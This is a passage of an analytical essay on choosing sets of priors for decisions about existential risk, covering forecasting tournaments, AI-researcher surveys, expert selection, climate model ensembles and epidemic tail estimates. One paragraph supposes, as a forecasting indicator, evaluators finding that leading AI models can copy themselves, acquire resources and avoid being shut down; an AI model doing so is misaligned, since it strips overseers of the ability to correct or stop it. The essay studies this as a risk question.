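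But the outcomes were not independent, because rapid progress in language models was behind all four. Someone who underestimated that progress was bound to be wrong four times, and treating the errors as separate counts one mistake repeatedly. Other forecasters also underestimated progress. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes an earlier set of forecasts for MATH and MMLU in which the true results were in the far upper tail. If we assume the opposite extreme from independence, that Olympiad gold would guarantee the other three outcomes, then the probability of all four is the probability of gold, and the ratio falls to 3.7. The superforecasters' likelihood is then 27% of the experts', so the superforecasters stay in the set.

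The true ratio could lie outside these two values, because the two groups may have disagreed about how closely the outcomes were linked. If the superforecasters saw them as tightly linked and the experts saw them as independent, the superforecasters gave the combined result about eleven times *more* probability than the experts did. We can't tell from the published figures, which give only a separate probability for each outcome. An organiser who plans to use the likelihood rule should also ask forecasters for some joint probabilities.

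Removing the superforecasters would not change a maxmin chooser's decision, because their risk estimates are the lower ones. The median probability of extinction from AI is 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts, so the upper probability is 3% with or without the superforecasters. Removing them does matter under alpha-maxmin. With α = 0.2, the two medians together give a score of 0.9%, just below the safeguard's 1% threshold, while the experts' median alone gives 3%.

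The rule is also sensitive to the boldest person on the panel. Suppose one enthusiast had given each of the four outcomes 95%. With τ = 0.15, including her forecasts would eliminate both groups, even assuming that gold guarantees the rest, because 8.6% is less than a tenth of 95%. She may simply expect every technology to advance quickly, and we could find that out only by scoring her forecasts on other subjects.

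A forecaster who gives low probabilities can regain a place only slowly after being excluded. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the likelihood ratio shifts towards the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it shifts towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09. The superforecasters would need about 26 independent results of that sort to offset one success by the experts. This is appropriate, since both groups expected the answer to be no, but we will therefore learn little about which group forecasts better from the tournament's very low forecasts for disasters by 2030 when no disaster happens.

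### All 38 questions

Picking four questions after seeing the answers is unfair to whoever did badly on them. On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

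Across all 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So the track record gives some reason to prefer tournament participants to the public, but hardly any to prefer one group of participants to another.

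Individual participants also failed to beat the simple methods of predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain that didn't require knowing which participants were better forecasters.

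The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk, and found correlations that were all close to zero, none of them significant. If accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold the same range of views about extinction, dropping the less accurate half won't make the set more pessimistic or more optimistic on average. It may well make the set narrower, but a decision maker would be wrong to take that as a sign of better evidence, because the narrowing would come from having fewer forecasters.

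Arguably, the AI questions should count for more when the subject is AI risk. In Cooke's method, calibration questions should preferably come from the same field, and a person who foresaw the pace of AI progress may have understood something that most others missed. But the estimate of extinction also depends on whether capable systems would turn against people and whether anyone could stop them, and the benchmark scores don't test those judgments. The AI results seem to justify more doubt about any low estimate based on an expectation of slow progress, but not throwing out every superforecaster. The decision maker can read a forecaster's reasons to check whether a low estimate depends on that expectation.

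### Forecasters that are machines

AI systems are building track records much faster than people can. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, one bot came 37th out of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places, the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). De Neufville, who has been working with an AI forecasting company, now thinks language models are close to competing with the best human forecasters (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete.

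Direct comparisons show the same trend. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, trailing the professionals by 12 points, so choosing forecasters by performance can help a great deal on questions like these.

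In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a likely tie on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It has not found language models to be as good as superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that its sample is small. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price on some questions. A system could do well on those questions by copying the price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it.

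Extinction has no market price worth copying, and the questions in these contests resolve quickly. Metaculus scored the bots in its spring 2026 round on 297 questions about events between January and May. Doing well on them shows that a system can read the news, find the relevant statistics and avoid overreacting. These skills help with some steps of an argument about extinction, such as estimating how fast computing power will grow, but the contests don't test the rest.

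A decision maker who admits superforecasters to her set because of their short-run accuracy has the same reason to admit the best AI systems. The AI models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, as of September 2026, was nearly six times the superforecasters' median from 2022. Because the two groups have equal records, she can't use those records to decide which figure is better, and the likelihood rule would keep both.

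### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 today, so Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose reciprocal scoring as a substitute. Organisers select forecasters with excellent records, divide them at random into separate teams, and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. The organisers can then score the teams within days. Karger and colleagues call this a silver standard, rather than the gold standard of comparing forecasts with what happens.

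The idea is that a team's best guess about what other careful people will conclude should also be its best guess about the truth. This works only if the teams expect each other to be careful. If each team expects the other to write down 1% without thinking, each scores best by writing 1% too, and neither gains by doing research. Collusion creates a similar problem. Karger and colleagues want ground rules that make such strategies impractical or unattractive, so that honest effort is the only equilibrium, the only situation in which no team could score better by changing only its own answer.

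They report that the two kinds of score are highly correlated on short-run questions. They also say that reciprocal scores deserve trust only when they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help predict things we can observe.

No ground rule protects against a mistake that both teams share. If two teams of superforecasters had predicted each other's estimates for the Olympiad in 2022, both could have written 2.3% and received perfect scores, even though the result would have surprised them. The method also gives a dissenter a reason to hide her view. If she puts the risk of an engineered pandemic at 20% but expects the other team to say 1%, she scores best by writing 1%. An organiser who used reciprocal scores to decide whom to keep would therefore select people who predict the consensus well. Under maxmin, this could remove the estimates that set the upper bound.

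Reciprocal questions are more useful if forecasters also give their own estimates, and Karger and colleagues recommend asking for both. Comparing the two answers can help interpret outliers. A respondent who puts extinction at 95% and expects the others to say 90% may well have misread the question. A respondent who says 95% but correctly predicts that the others will say 3% knows how unusual his view is, and his reasons are worth hearing.

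## Whose judgments should set the bounds?

Track records rule out few serious candidates, so a decision maker still has to choose whom to ask. That choice can matter more than anything she does with the answers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. People at a Harvard book talk answered nearly the same question in March 2026, and their median was about 50%. A maxmin chooser who used the median as her upper probability would pay up to ten times as much for the same safeguard if she polled the audience instead of the researchers.

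### What each group knows

Machine-learning researchers build AI systems and may well see the first signs of trouble. But a forecast of extinction also depends on how an AI could gain power over people and how governments would respond, and writing software teaches little about either. Few researchers have studied the subject closely. AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey, and its *FAQ* defending the survey reports that only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he doubts most respondents analyse the risk carefully.

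AI-safety specialists know the arguments much better than superforecasters do, but many of them chose the field because they already thought the danger was great. A commenter on a Forecasting Research Institute post suspects that they are also biased because, if they are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters would lose little by changing their minds. These are reasons to check the specialists' arguments, but not to ignore them. Oncologists also chose their field believing that cancer was dangerous, and we trust their estimates, but unlike AI-safety specialists, they can compare their estimates with the number of people who die.

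Scholars who study existential risk as a whole can compare threats, which few specialists do. They also form a small community that overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and regards AI as a major threat. In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement may have persuaded the experts with good arguments, or it may have attracted people who were already worried. Either way, the gap between the two groups' forecasts reflects their social circles as well as their expertise.

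Biosecurity experts know which steps in making a pathogen are hard, and some have seen evidence too dangerous to publish. They are reliable on those steps but less reliable on how soon AI will help with them, as their forecasts for the virology test showed. Superforecasters are practiced at weighing conflicting evidence but often have little technical knowledge. Their reputation also comes from short-run questions, which in one large contest were open for an average of 214 days.

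The public would suffer the catastrophe and pay for the safeguard, so people have a strong claim to decide how cautious the government should be, which in the alpha-maxmin rule means choosing α. This is a weaker reason to let their probabilities set the bounds, because people can have the right to refuse a risk without being able to estimate it.

### Who replies

AI Impacts emailed the 2023 survey to 18,459 working addresses and got replies from 2,778 people, or 15%. Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts answers that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Its best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", so enthusiasts can't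 have produced that figure.

Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate of risk.

A simple formula shows how much bias the critics need. If a share s of respondents are worried, and worried researchers are k times as likely to reply as others, the true share of worried researchers is

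s / (s + k(1 − s)).

In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), 40% of respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. If people with that view were three times as likely as others to respond (k = 3), the true share would be about 18%. Discussing the 40% figure in the comments on the paper, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that even a twofold difference in response rates would surprise him, given how little the invitation revealed.

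The median is therefore fairly safe from response bias, but an upper bound taken from the tail is less so. Suppose a decision maker uses the 95th percentile as her upper bound, and researchers with estimates above the true 95th percentile are three times as likely to reply as everyone else. The true 95th percentile is then only about the 86th percentile of the answers she has, so her bound would be too high. The 10.3% with a great interest in the subject could also account for the entire top 5% of answers, even though removing them would not change the median. The full hull has the opposite problem, because missing answers can only make it too narrow.

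Dietterich also objects to the questions, some of which asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. Not every researcher accepts that assumption. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different wordings and got a median of 5% or 10% for each. This is good evidence that small changes of wording matter little, but every version asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment, so the results don't test his complaint that the whole approach invites alarm.

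Another worry is that people unused to small probabilities write 5% when they mean something far smaller. AI Impacts replies that someone whose real guess was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, but accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This survey's lower bound is therefore less reliable than its median.

The Harvard figures show how strong selection effects can be when nobody tries to limit them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who came to hear Soares present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both before and after the event. Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band in about an hour, although the average rose by only 6 points. Among those who knew little about the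 subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

Some of the gap between 5% and 50% has causes other than who attended. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. On a second question, which used the same wording as earlier polls, 93% of the audience agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

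### People who won't give a number

Dietterich read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers asking for more work. She suspects that surveys therefore attract junior people and those keen to be heard. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the survey but regretted it, because he thought the questions encouraged baseless speculation.

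These people had different reasons, which call for different treatments. We can't infer Mitchell's estimate from her silence. Someone who thinks the whole idea is confused might have written a number close to zero. Leaving such people out raises the average and can raise a trimmed upper bound, though it doesn't change the upper end of the full hull. Suppose 100 people answer and eight of them say 50% or more, which puts the 95th percentile at 50% or above. If another 100 refused because they found the idea absurd, and we count them as near zero, those eight become 4% of the total and the 95th percentile falls below 50%.

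A third kind of refuser thinks the evidence doesn't support any single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defends this position with the example of a die that definitely has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. We can justify a confidence of 1/6 in rolling a star, but the probability could be as high as 4/6. CSET argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, so a single probability is often the wrong tool.

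If we represent total ignorance by the interval from 0 to 1, a single totally ignorant expert widens the hull to that whole interval. Averaging widens it less. With equal weights, nine experts at 5% and one at 0 to 1 give an interval from 4.5% to 14.5%. Omitting the tenth expert gives exactly 5%, which hides the only ambiguity anyone on the panel reported. But most experts who refuse to give a probability don't say whether ignorance is the reason, and it would be absurd to treat every unanswered email as a declaration of ignorance.

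We could ask non-respondents for their views. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older survey on when machines would match human abilities. After a conference speaker wrote that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", the organisers picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email. Only three answered, and all three expected such machines sooner than the average for their group. That is mild evidence against the fear that the survey had missed the sceptics, but we still know little about the 25 who did not reply. AI Impacts later invited non-respondents to explain why they had not taken part, and two of the twelve who did so worried about how people would use the results.

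### Eight weeks of argument

Before choosing between groups, a decision maker might hope that discussion would bring them together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. To find 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse of humanity lasting at least a million years.

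Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They read background material, argued online and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI that spring.

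Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The gap's persistence is more informative. Each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause. A set that included every participant's final answer would have to run from 0.0001% to 55%, which is wider than the range between the medians.

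The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best candidate was METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group concluding that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic would then raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but thought this event only 1% likely. The median concerned participant thought it 25% likely and would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to about 23% if it didn't happen. For a typical pair, learning whether it happened would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

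Other events would change only one group's estimates. A theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI with human aims would cut the concerned group's median to 2% but leave the sceptics' median unchanged. A decision maker who includes both views today should therefore expect to need both in 2030. However, participants' predictions of how their estimates would change may be unreliable. Several concerned participants expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, then revised those estimates when politicians began to take an interest.

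The two sides agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider group of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a severe fall in human well-being.

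| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned median | Sceptical median | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any of the bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that both groups are concerned but disagree strongly about the timing. The table supports this only in part. Most of the fall in the ratio comes from widening the definition rather than lengthening the period. In percentage points, the wider definition increases the gap and the longer period then reduces it by almost two thirds. The sceptics' 30% covers all the bad outcomes, so it doesn't mean they expect AI to wipe out humanity eventually.

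The remaining disagreement goes beyond AI. Sceptics trusted historical precedents and tended to think that extinction requires a long series of things to go wrong. The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments and thought that a long series of things must go right for humanity to survive. Excluding either group's judgments therefore also means choosing how to reason about events that have never happened.

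### Experts who share a source

Ten people who read the same newspaper are not ten witnesses to the events it describes. To see what this means for a panel, suppose that each expert's estimate equals the truth plus an error that everyone shares and an error of their own. (The arithmetic works best with the logarithm of the odds.) If ρ is the correlation between two experts' total errors, then averaging n experts is only as informative as averaging

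n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, fifteen experts are worth about 1.9 independent experts, and 2,778 are worth about 2.

The spread of their answers reflects only their individual errors, because the shared error moves every answer by the same amount. If the individual errors shrink while the shared error stays the same, the answers draw closer together and ρ rises. If the shared error is three times the size of a typical individual error, ρ is 0.9 and the fifteen experts provide only as much information as 1.1 independent experts. Closely clustered answers can therefore produce a narrow set of priors even when the truth lies well outside it.

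The existential-risk specialists in the XPT, who agreed more closely than the other groups, may be such a cluster, and AI forecasters in general may be one too. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. One participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their team had copied the structure of a single well-known estimate and put in their own numbers. But superforecasters received the same material and their median was far below 5%, so forecasters can read these estimates without adopting them.

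People also learn from those they trust. In the adversarial collaboration, each side's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. For the concerned group, the question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the group's median would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, rather than just follow their friends. Even so, a decision maker who later counted the researchers and their followers separately would be counting the same evidence twice.

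Agreement among experts who learned from the same sources can still be good evidence. Chemists all learned the boiling point of water from similar textbooks, which deserve trust because anyone can check them with a thermometer. Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked this way, so a shared mistake could last for decades. A decision maker can look for people who reached their estimates by different routes, and ask each of them which sources and arguments mattered most. If twelve of fifteen name the same essay, she should examine its arguments.

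### Rules for admission

Fixing the selection rule before seeing any answers can help prevent organisers from choosing a panel for the answers it will give. AI Impacts did this by writing to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI venues. The organisers could not drop a researcher for giving an unwelcome answer. When they expanded from two venues to six, the answers on extinction stayed much the same. But whoever writes the rule can often guess what answers it will produce. Mitchell complains that the six venues exclude the main conferences on AI ethics, where researchers might worry less about extinction and more about present harms. A fixed rule can also exclude someone who makes an important discovery soon after it is set.

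Another approach is to balance the panel across schools of thought, as the adversarial collaboration did with its two groups of eleven. This prevents one community from filling every seat, but someone has to decide what counts as a school and how many seats it gets. The average of all 22 final answers was about 12%, but with three sceptics for every concerned participant it would have been about 6%. There is no special reason to use either ratio. The full hull avoids having to choose a ratio, since it needs only one representative of each view, but one person with an eccentric view could then get a seat by claiming to represent a separate school.

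A third rule lets outsiders challenge the list. Anyone could propose a missing expert or question a listed one, and the organisers would have to publish their reply. Mitchell could then argue for including the ethics researchers, and the forecaster with unusual evidence would have a chance to join after the deadline. The rule would also favour people with time and a stake in the result. Under maxmin, a campaigner for more spending needs to get only one very high estimate admitted, while an opponent has to keep out every such estimate. The organisers could reduce this advantage by judging a challenge on the candidate's knowledge and reasons before anyone reveals the candidate's estimate. That is harder with well-known experts, whose estimates are often already public.

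## Can disagreement between models supply the set?

A decision maker could avoid some of these arguments about which experts to include by using scientific models. If several research groups have each built a quantitative model of a danger, she can treat the probability distribution from each model as one prior and use these priors as her set. Other researchers can rerun a model, change an assumption and see how much the result changes, which they can't do with a forecaster's hunch.

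### Twenty distributions for one number

The best-developed example is climate sensitivity, which is how much the average surface temperature eventually rises if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (Millner, Dietz and Heal, 2012) takes 20 published probability distributions for this number and treats each one as a prior. The distributions disagree because the research groups represented the physics differently and used different statistical methods and observations.

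Millner and colleagues reject both averaging the 20 distributions, as a Bayesian would, and keeping only the best one, as many scientists would prefer. Choosing the best would require new data, because the groups have already used the historical temperature record to produce their estimates. Averaging requires weights, which would be largely subjective because the estimates overlap in ways nobody can yet measure. Heal and Millner (2015) object that standard decision theory then treats these subjective judgements just like probabilities that researchers obtained by fitting models to data. Keeping the distributions separate preserves the distinction between the subjective judgements and the fitted probabilities.

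Millner and colleagues still need weights, because they don't use maxmin, which they consider too extreme. Under their rule, the smooth ambiguity model, the value of an option is

V = Σ pₘ φ(EUₘ),

where EUₘ is its expected utility under model m, pₘ is the weight on that model, and φ is a curved function that makes bad results count for more. They give every model a weight of 1/20 for want of a reason to do anything else. With more and more aversion to ambiguity, the models with the lowest expected utility dominate, until only the worst one matters, as under maxmin.

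A maxmin chooser doesn't need the weights, but she still has to decide what counts as a separate model. In Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, an earlier version of the work, several of the 20 curves come in pairs because the same researchers ran the same analysis with both an expert's prior for the sensitivity and a uniform one. Equal weights count such a study twice. The repetition doesn't affect maxmin, but some of the spread in her set then comes from the choice of prior rather than from disagreement about the climate.

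She also has to decide which disagreements to include. The 20 priors cover only climate sensitivity, but economists also disagree about the damage from a given amount of warming. Millner and colleagues run their calculations separately under two damage functions, one in which 5°C of warming reduces economic output by 6.5% and one in which it reduces output by 25%. If she included both functions, her set would have 40 combinations of prior and damage function, and her worst case would come from the steeper function.

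### Models with common ancestors

Climate models are less independent than their number suggests. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by the patterns of temperature and rainfall in their control simulations, and recovered many of the known relationships between them. Models resembled each other when they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. Kuma and colleagues (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, traced the models' code. According to the science magazine Eos, their family tree sorts 167 models into 12 main families by how they treat the atmosphere. Models in the same family often have similar climate properties.

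When the models are averaged, this causes double counting, much as happens with experts who share a source. Kuma and colleagues propose weighting by family or by shared code, and find that this partly reconciles the different sensitivities of the last two generations of models. The convex hull doesn't need such a correction, but it omits models that nobody has built. If all 12 families inherited the same simplification about clouds, the truth could lie outside the hull, and reweighting the existing models would not move its ends far enough to include it.

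Nobody designed the collection to cover what is possible, either. Masson and Knutti point out that projections are often equally weighted averages across models, even though it is unclear how the models were sampled. A modelling centre tries to build the most realistic model its resources allow, so the collection may include no model of a climate that is physically possible but unlikely. Stainforth, Downing and colleagues conclude in *Issues in the interpretation of climate model ensembles to inform decisions* (2007) that the spread of a collection gives at best a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty. A planner therefore can't dismiss the futures inside the range, but the actual future may lie outside it.

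Their conclusion assumes that every model in the collection is credible. In a draft of their study, Kuma and colleagues (2022) note that several models of the newest generation have a much higher climate sensitivity than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated by combining several lines of evidence. A maxmin chooser who included every model would take her upper bound from these high-sensitivity models. Her set could be too wide at the upper end and still miss a possibility that no modeller has thought of.

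Defenders of the method have reasonable replies. A follow-up to Masson and Knutti's work, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, finds that newer models agree better with observations and that the poorest models have disappeared, even though most of the newer ones descend from older models. Modellers may share code because it works. Millner and colleagues stress that the basic physics, such as carbon dioxide trapping heat, isn't in dispute, which limits how wrong all the models can be together. And a set that is too narrow may still be better than a single distribution, because it at least shows a planner that the number isn't scientifically settled.

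These replies are fairly convincing for climate sensitivity, where every group works from the same laws of physics and can check its model against a long record of temperatures. They are much weaker for extinction, where groups have no comparable shared theory and no long record to check their models against.

### A margin around each model

One way to allow for errors that all the models share is to add the distributions that lie close to each model. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, study a decision maker who fears that her model is slightly wrong, and limit how wrong it can be by relative entropy. For a model q and another distribution p, this is

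R(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

R(p‖q) is zero if p and q are identical and grows as p moves away from q. If Q is the collection of models, the enlarged set contains every p within radius η of at least one model, meaning that R(p‖q) ≤ η for at least one q in Q.

With only two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, p and q are single probabilities and the formula becomes

R = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

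Suppose a model gives a catastrophe a 1% chance. The distance to 5% is 0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99), or about 0.04, so a ball with that radius reaches 5%. The distance to 90% is 3.82, as a worked example in QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* shows. The table gives the upper probability for three models and three radii.

| Probability in the model | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.1 |
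|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.82% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 8.4% | 17% |

The same radius raises small probabilities by a much larger factor than large ones. A radius of 0.01 raises 0.1% about eightfold, but 5% by only two thirds. This makes some sense, since rare events leave little data with which to detect a model's errors, but it also makes the radius decisive for the low-probability risks considered here. If all the models give 0.1%, a maxmin chooser who trusts them, and so sets the radius to zero, declines the safeguard with a threshold of 1%, but she buys it once the radius exceeds about 0.014.

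Economists often choose the radius by how hard it would be to tell two distributions apart with the available data. This works well for quarterly economic statistics but badly for catastrophes. Suppose two models put the probability of a catastrophe per century at 0.1% and 1%, and 1% is correct. On average, a century of observation would raise the log odds in favour of 1% by only 0.014. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires an increase of about 3, which would take more than 20,000 years. If a decision maker has only one century of data and includes in her set every distribution that the data couldn't exclude by this standard, her radius is 3. With a model that gives 0.1%, her upper probability is then about 53%.

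Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, suggest a more useful exercise. They vary the strength of the concern about errors and trace how the worst-case probabilities change, much as Athanassoglou and Bosetti examine a decision over a range of weights. For the safeguard, the question becomes whether the models' probabilities could be too low by a factor of ten, and someone who knows how the models work may have a view on that.

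### A penalty in place of a boundary

A ball has a sharp edge, so a distribution just outside it counts for nothing. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, use a penalty that grows with distance. They separate structured models, which have some scientific motivation, from unstructured ones, which are only statistical variations and serve as what they call a "protective belt". In the version with relative entropy, the value of an option f is

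V(f) = min over p of {E_p[u(f)] + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q)}.

The minimum now runs over all distributions, but those far from every model carry a large penalty and rarely matter. A small λ means little trust in the models. With an infinite λ, the penalty excludes everything outside Q, and the rule is ordinary maxmin over the models. The calculation is easier than it looks, because the value also equals

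min over q in Q of −λ ln E_q[e^(−u(f)/λ)],

which uses only the original models.

The drawback is that one λ implies very different margins for different stakes. If a catastrophe costs L and its absence costs nothing, the rule acts as if the probability were

p* = q e^(L/λ) / (1 − q + q e^(L/λ)).

If a model gives a probability of 0.1% and λ is 200, p* is 0.16% for a loss of 100 and 13% for a loss of 1,000, although the model and the evidence for it are the same. QuantEcon draws attention to this dependence on context. It is a serious weakness for existential risk, where the stakes are enormous and disputed, so a decision maker who wants her set to represent evidence should prefer the fixed radius.

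Either version will sometimes lead her to go against all her models, as when she buys the safeguard although each of them gives 0.1%. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that, under their other axioms, only a decision maker who uses plain maxmin over Q always follows the models when they agree. With relative entropy, the conflict is limited, because she will still prefer to bet on one event over another if the first is at least as likely under every model.

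Overruling models seems easier to defend than overruling experts. The minister who added 8% to her set had to explain why she knew better than everyone she had consulted. Someone who adds a margin around a model only needs to point out that the model is a simplification, which its builders will usually admit. This justifies adding a margin but doesn't determine its size.

A margin of this kind cannot include a possibility that every model excludes. If q assigns an event zero probability and p assigns it a positive probability, the relative entropy of p with respect to q is infinite, so p falls outside the set for any finite radius.

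### What past epidemics can tell us

Pandemics have a long historical record, and researchers have fitted more than one distribution to it. *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) uses 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed more than about a thousand people. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger collection that begins in 1600, and measures each epidemic by its deaths per year as a share of world population.

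Both fits have a heavy tail, in which the chance that an epidemic exceeds size x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−a). The exponent a is about 0.7 for Marani and colleagues and about 0.6 for Cirillo and Taleb. An epidemic ten times as severe is therefore only about five times as rare under the first fit and four times as rare under the second. The two fits use different measures of severity, so their exponents are not strictly competing estimates.

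Small differences in the exponent matter because a catastrophe lies far out in the tail. If an epidemic that kills at least 0.1% of humanity occurs once every 50 years on average, each exponent gives a different chance of one that kills at least 10%.

| Exponent | How much rarer than the 0.1% epidemic | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16 times | 12% |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 8% |
| 1.5 (a thinner tail, for comparison) | 1,000 times | 0.2% |

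The first two rows could serve as a small set of priors, but their upper probability of 12% is hard to believe. In the surveys described earlier, superforecasters in 2022 and AI experts in 2026 gave about 10% for a catastrophe of this size by 2100 from all causes combined. Most of the deadliest epidemics struck before antibiotics, vaccines and modern sanitation, so a curve fitted to them may well overstate the danger from natural epidemics today. Both fits share this weakness because they draw on much the same history. As with climate models, their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

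The estimated chance of extinction depends almost entirely on a mathematical convention. A plain power law gives some chance to an epidemic that kills more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb avoid this by replacing a death toll x with −H ln(1 − x/H), where H is the world's population, and fitting the tail to the transformed numbers. A toll of 10% becomes 0.105H. A toll that leaves 5,000 survivors out of eight billion becomes about 14.3H, 136 times as large. With an exponent of 0.6, the chance of extinction is then roughly one nineteenth of the chance of losing a tenth of humanity. But no recorded epidemic came close to killing everyone, so the data can't distinguish this transformation from others that treat known epidemics the same way and give a very different chance of extinction. Cirillo and Taleb designed it to estimate average losses, for which it is better suited.

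Neither data set contains an engineered pandemic. A person might design a pathogen to kill as many people as possible, which natural selection doesn't favour, and several releases could happen at once. A decision maker could add a separate estimate for engineered pathogens, but it would have to come from another source, such as the biosecurity experts' forecasts. She can't get it by enlarging the ball around a model of natural epidemics, because such a model gives engineered ones zero probability.

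### Models of AI

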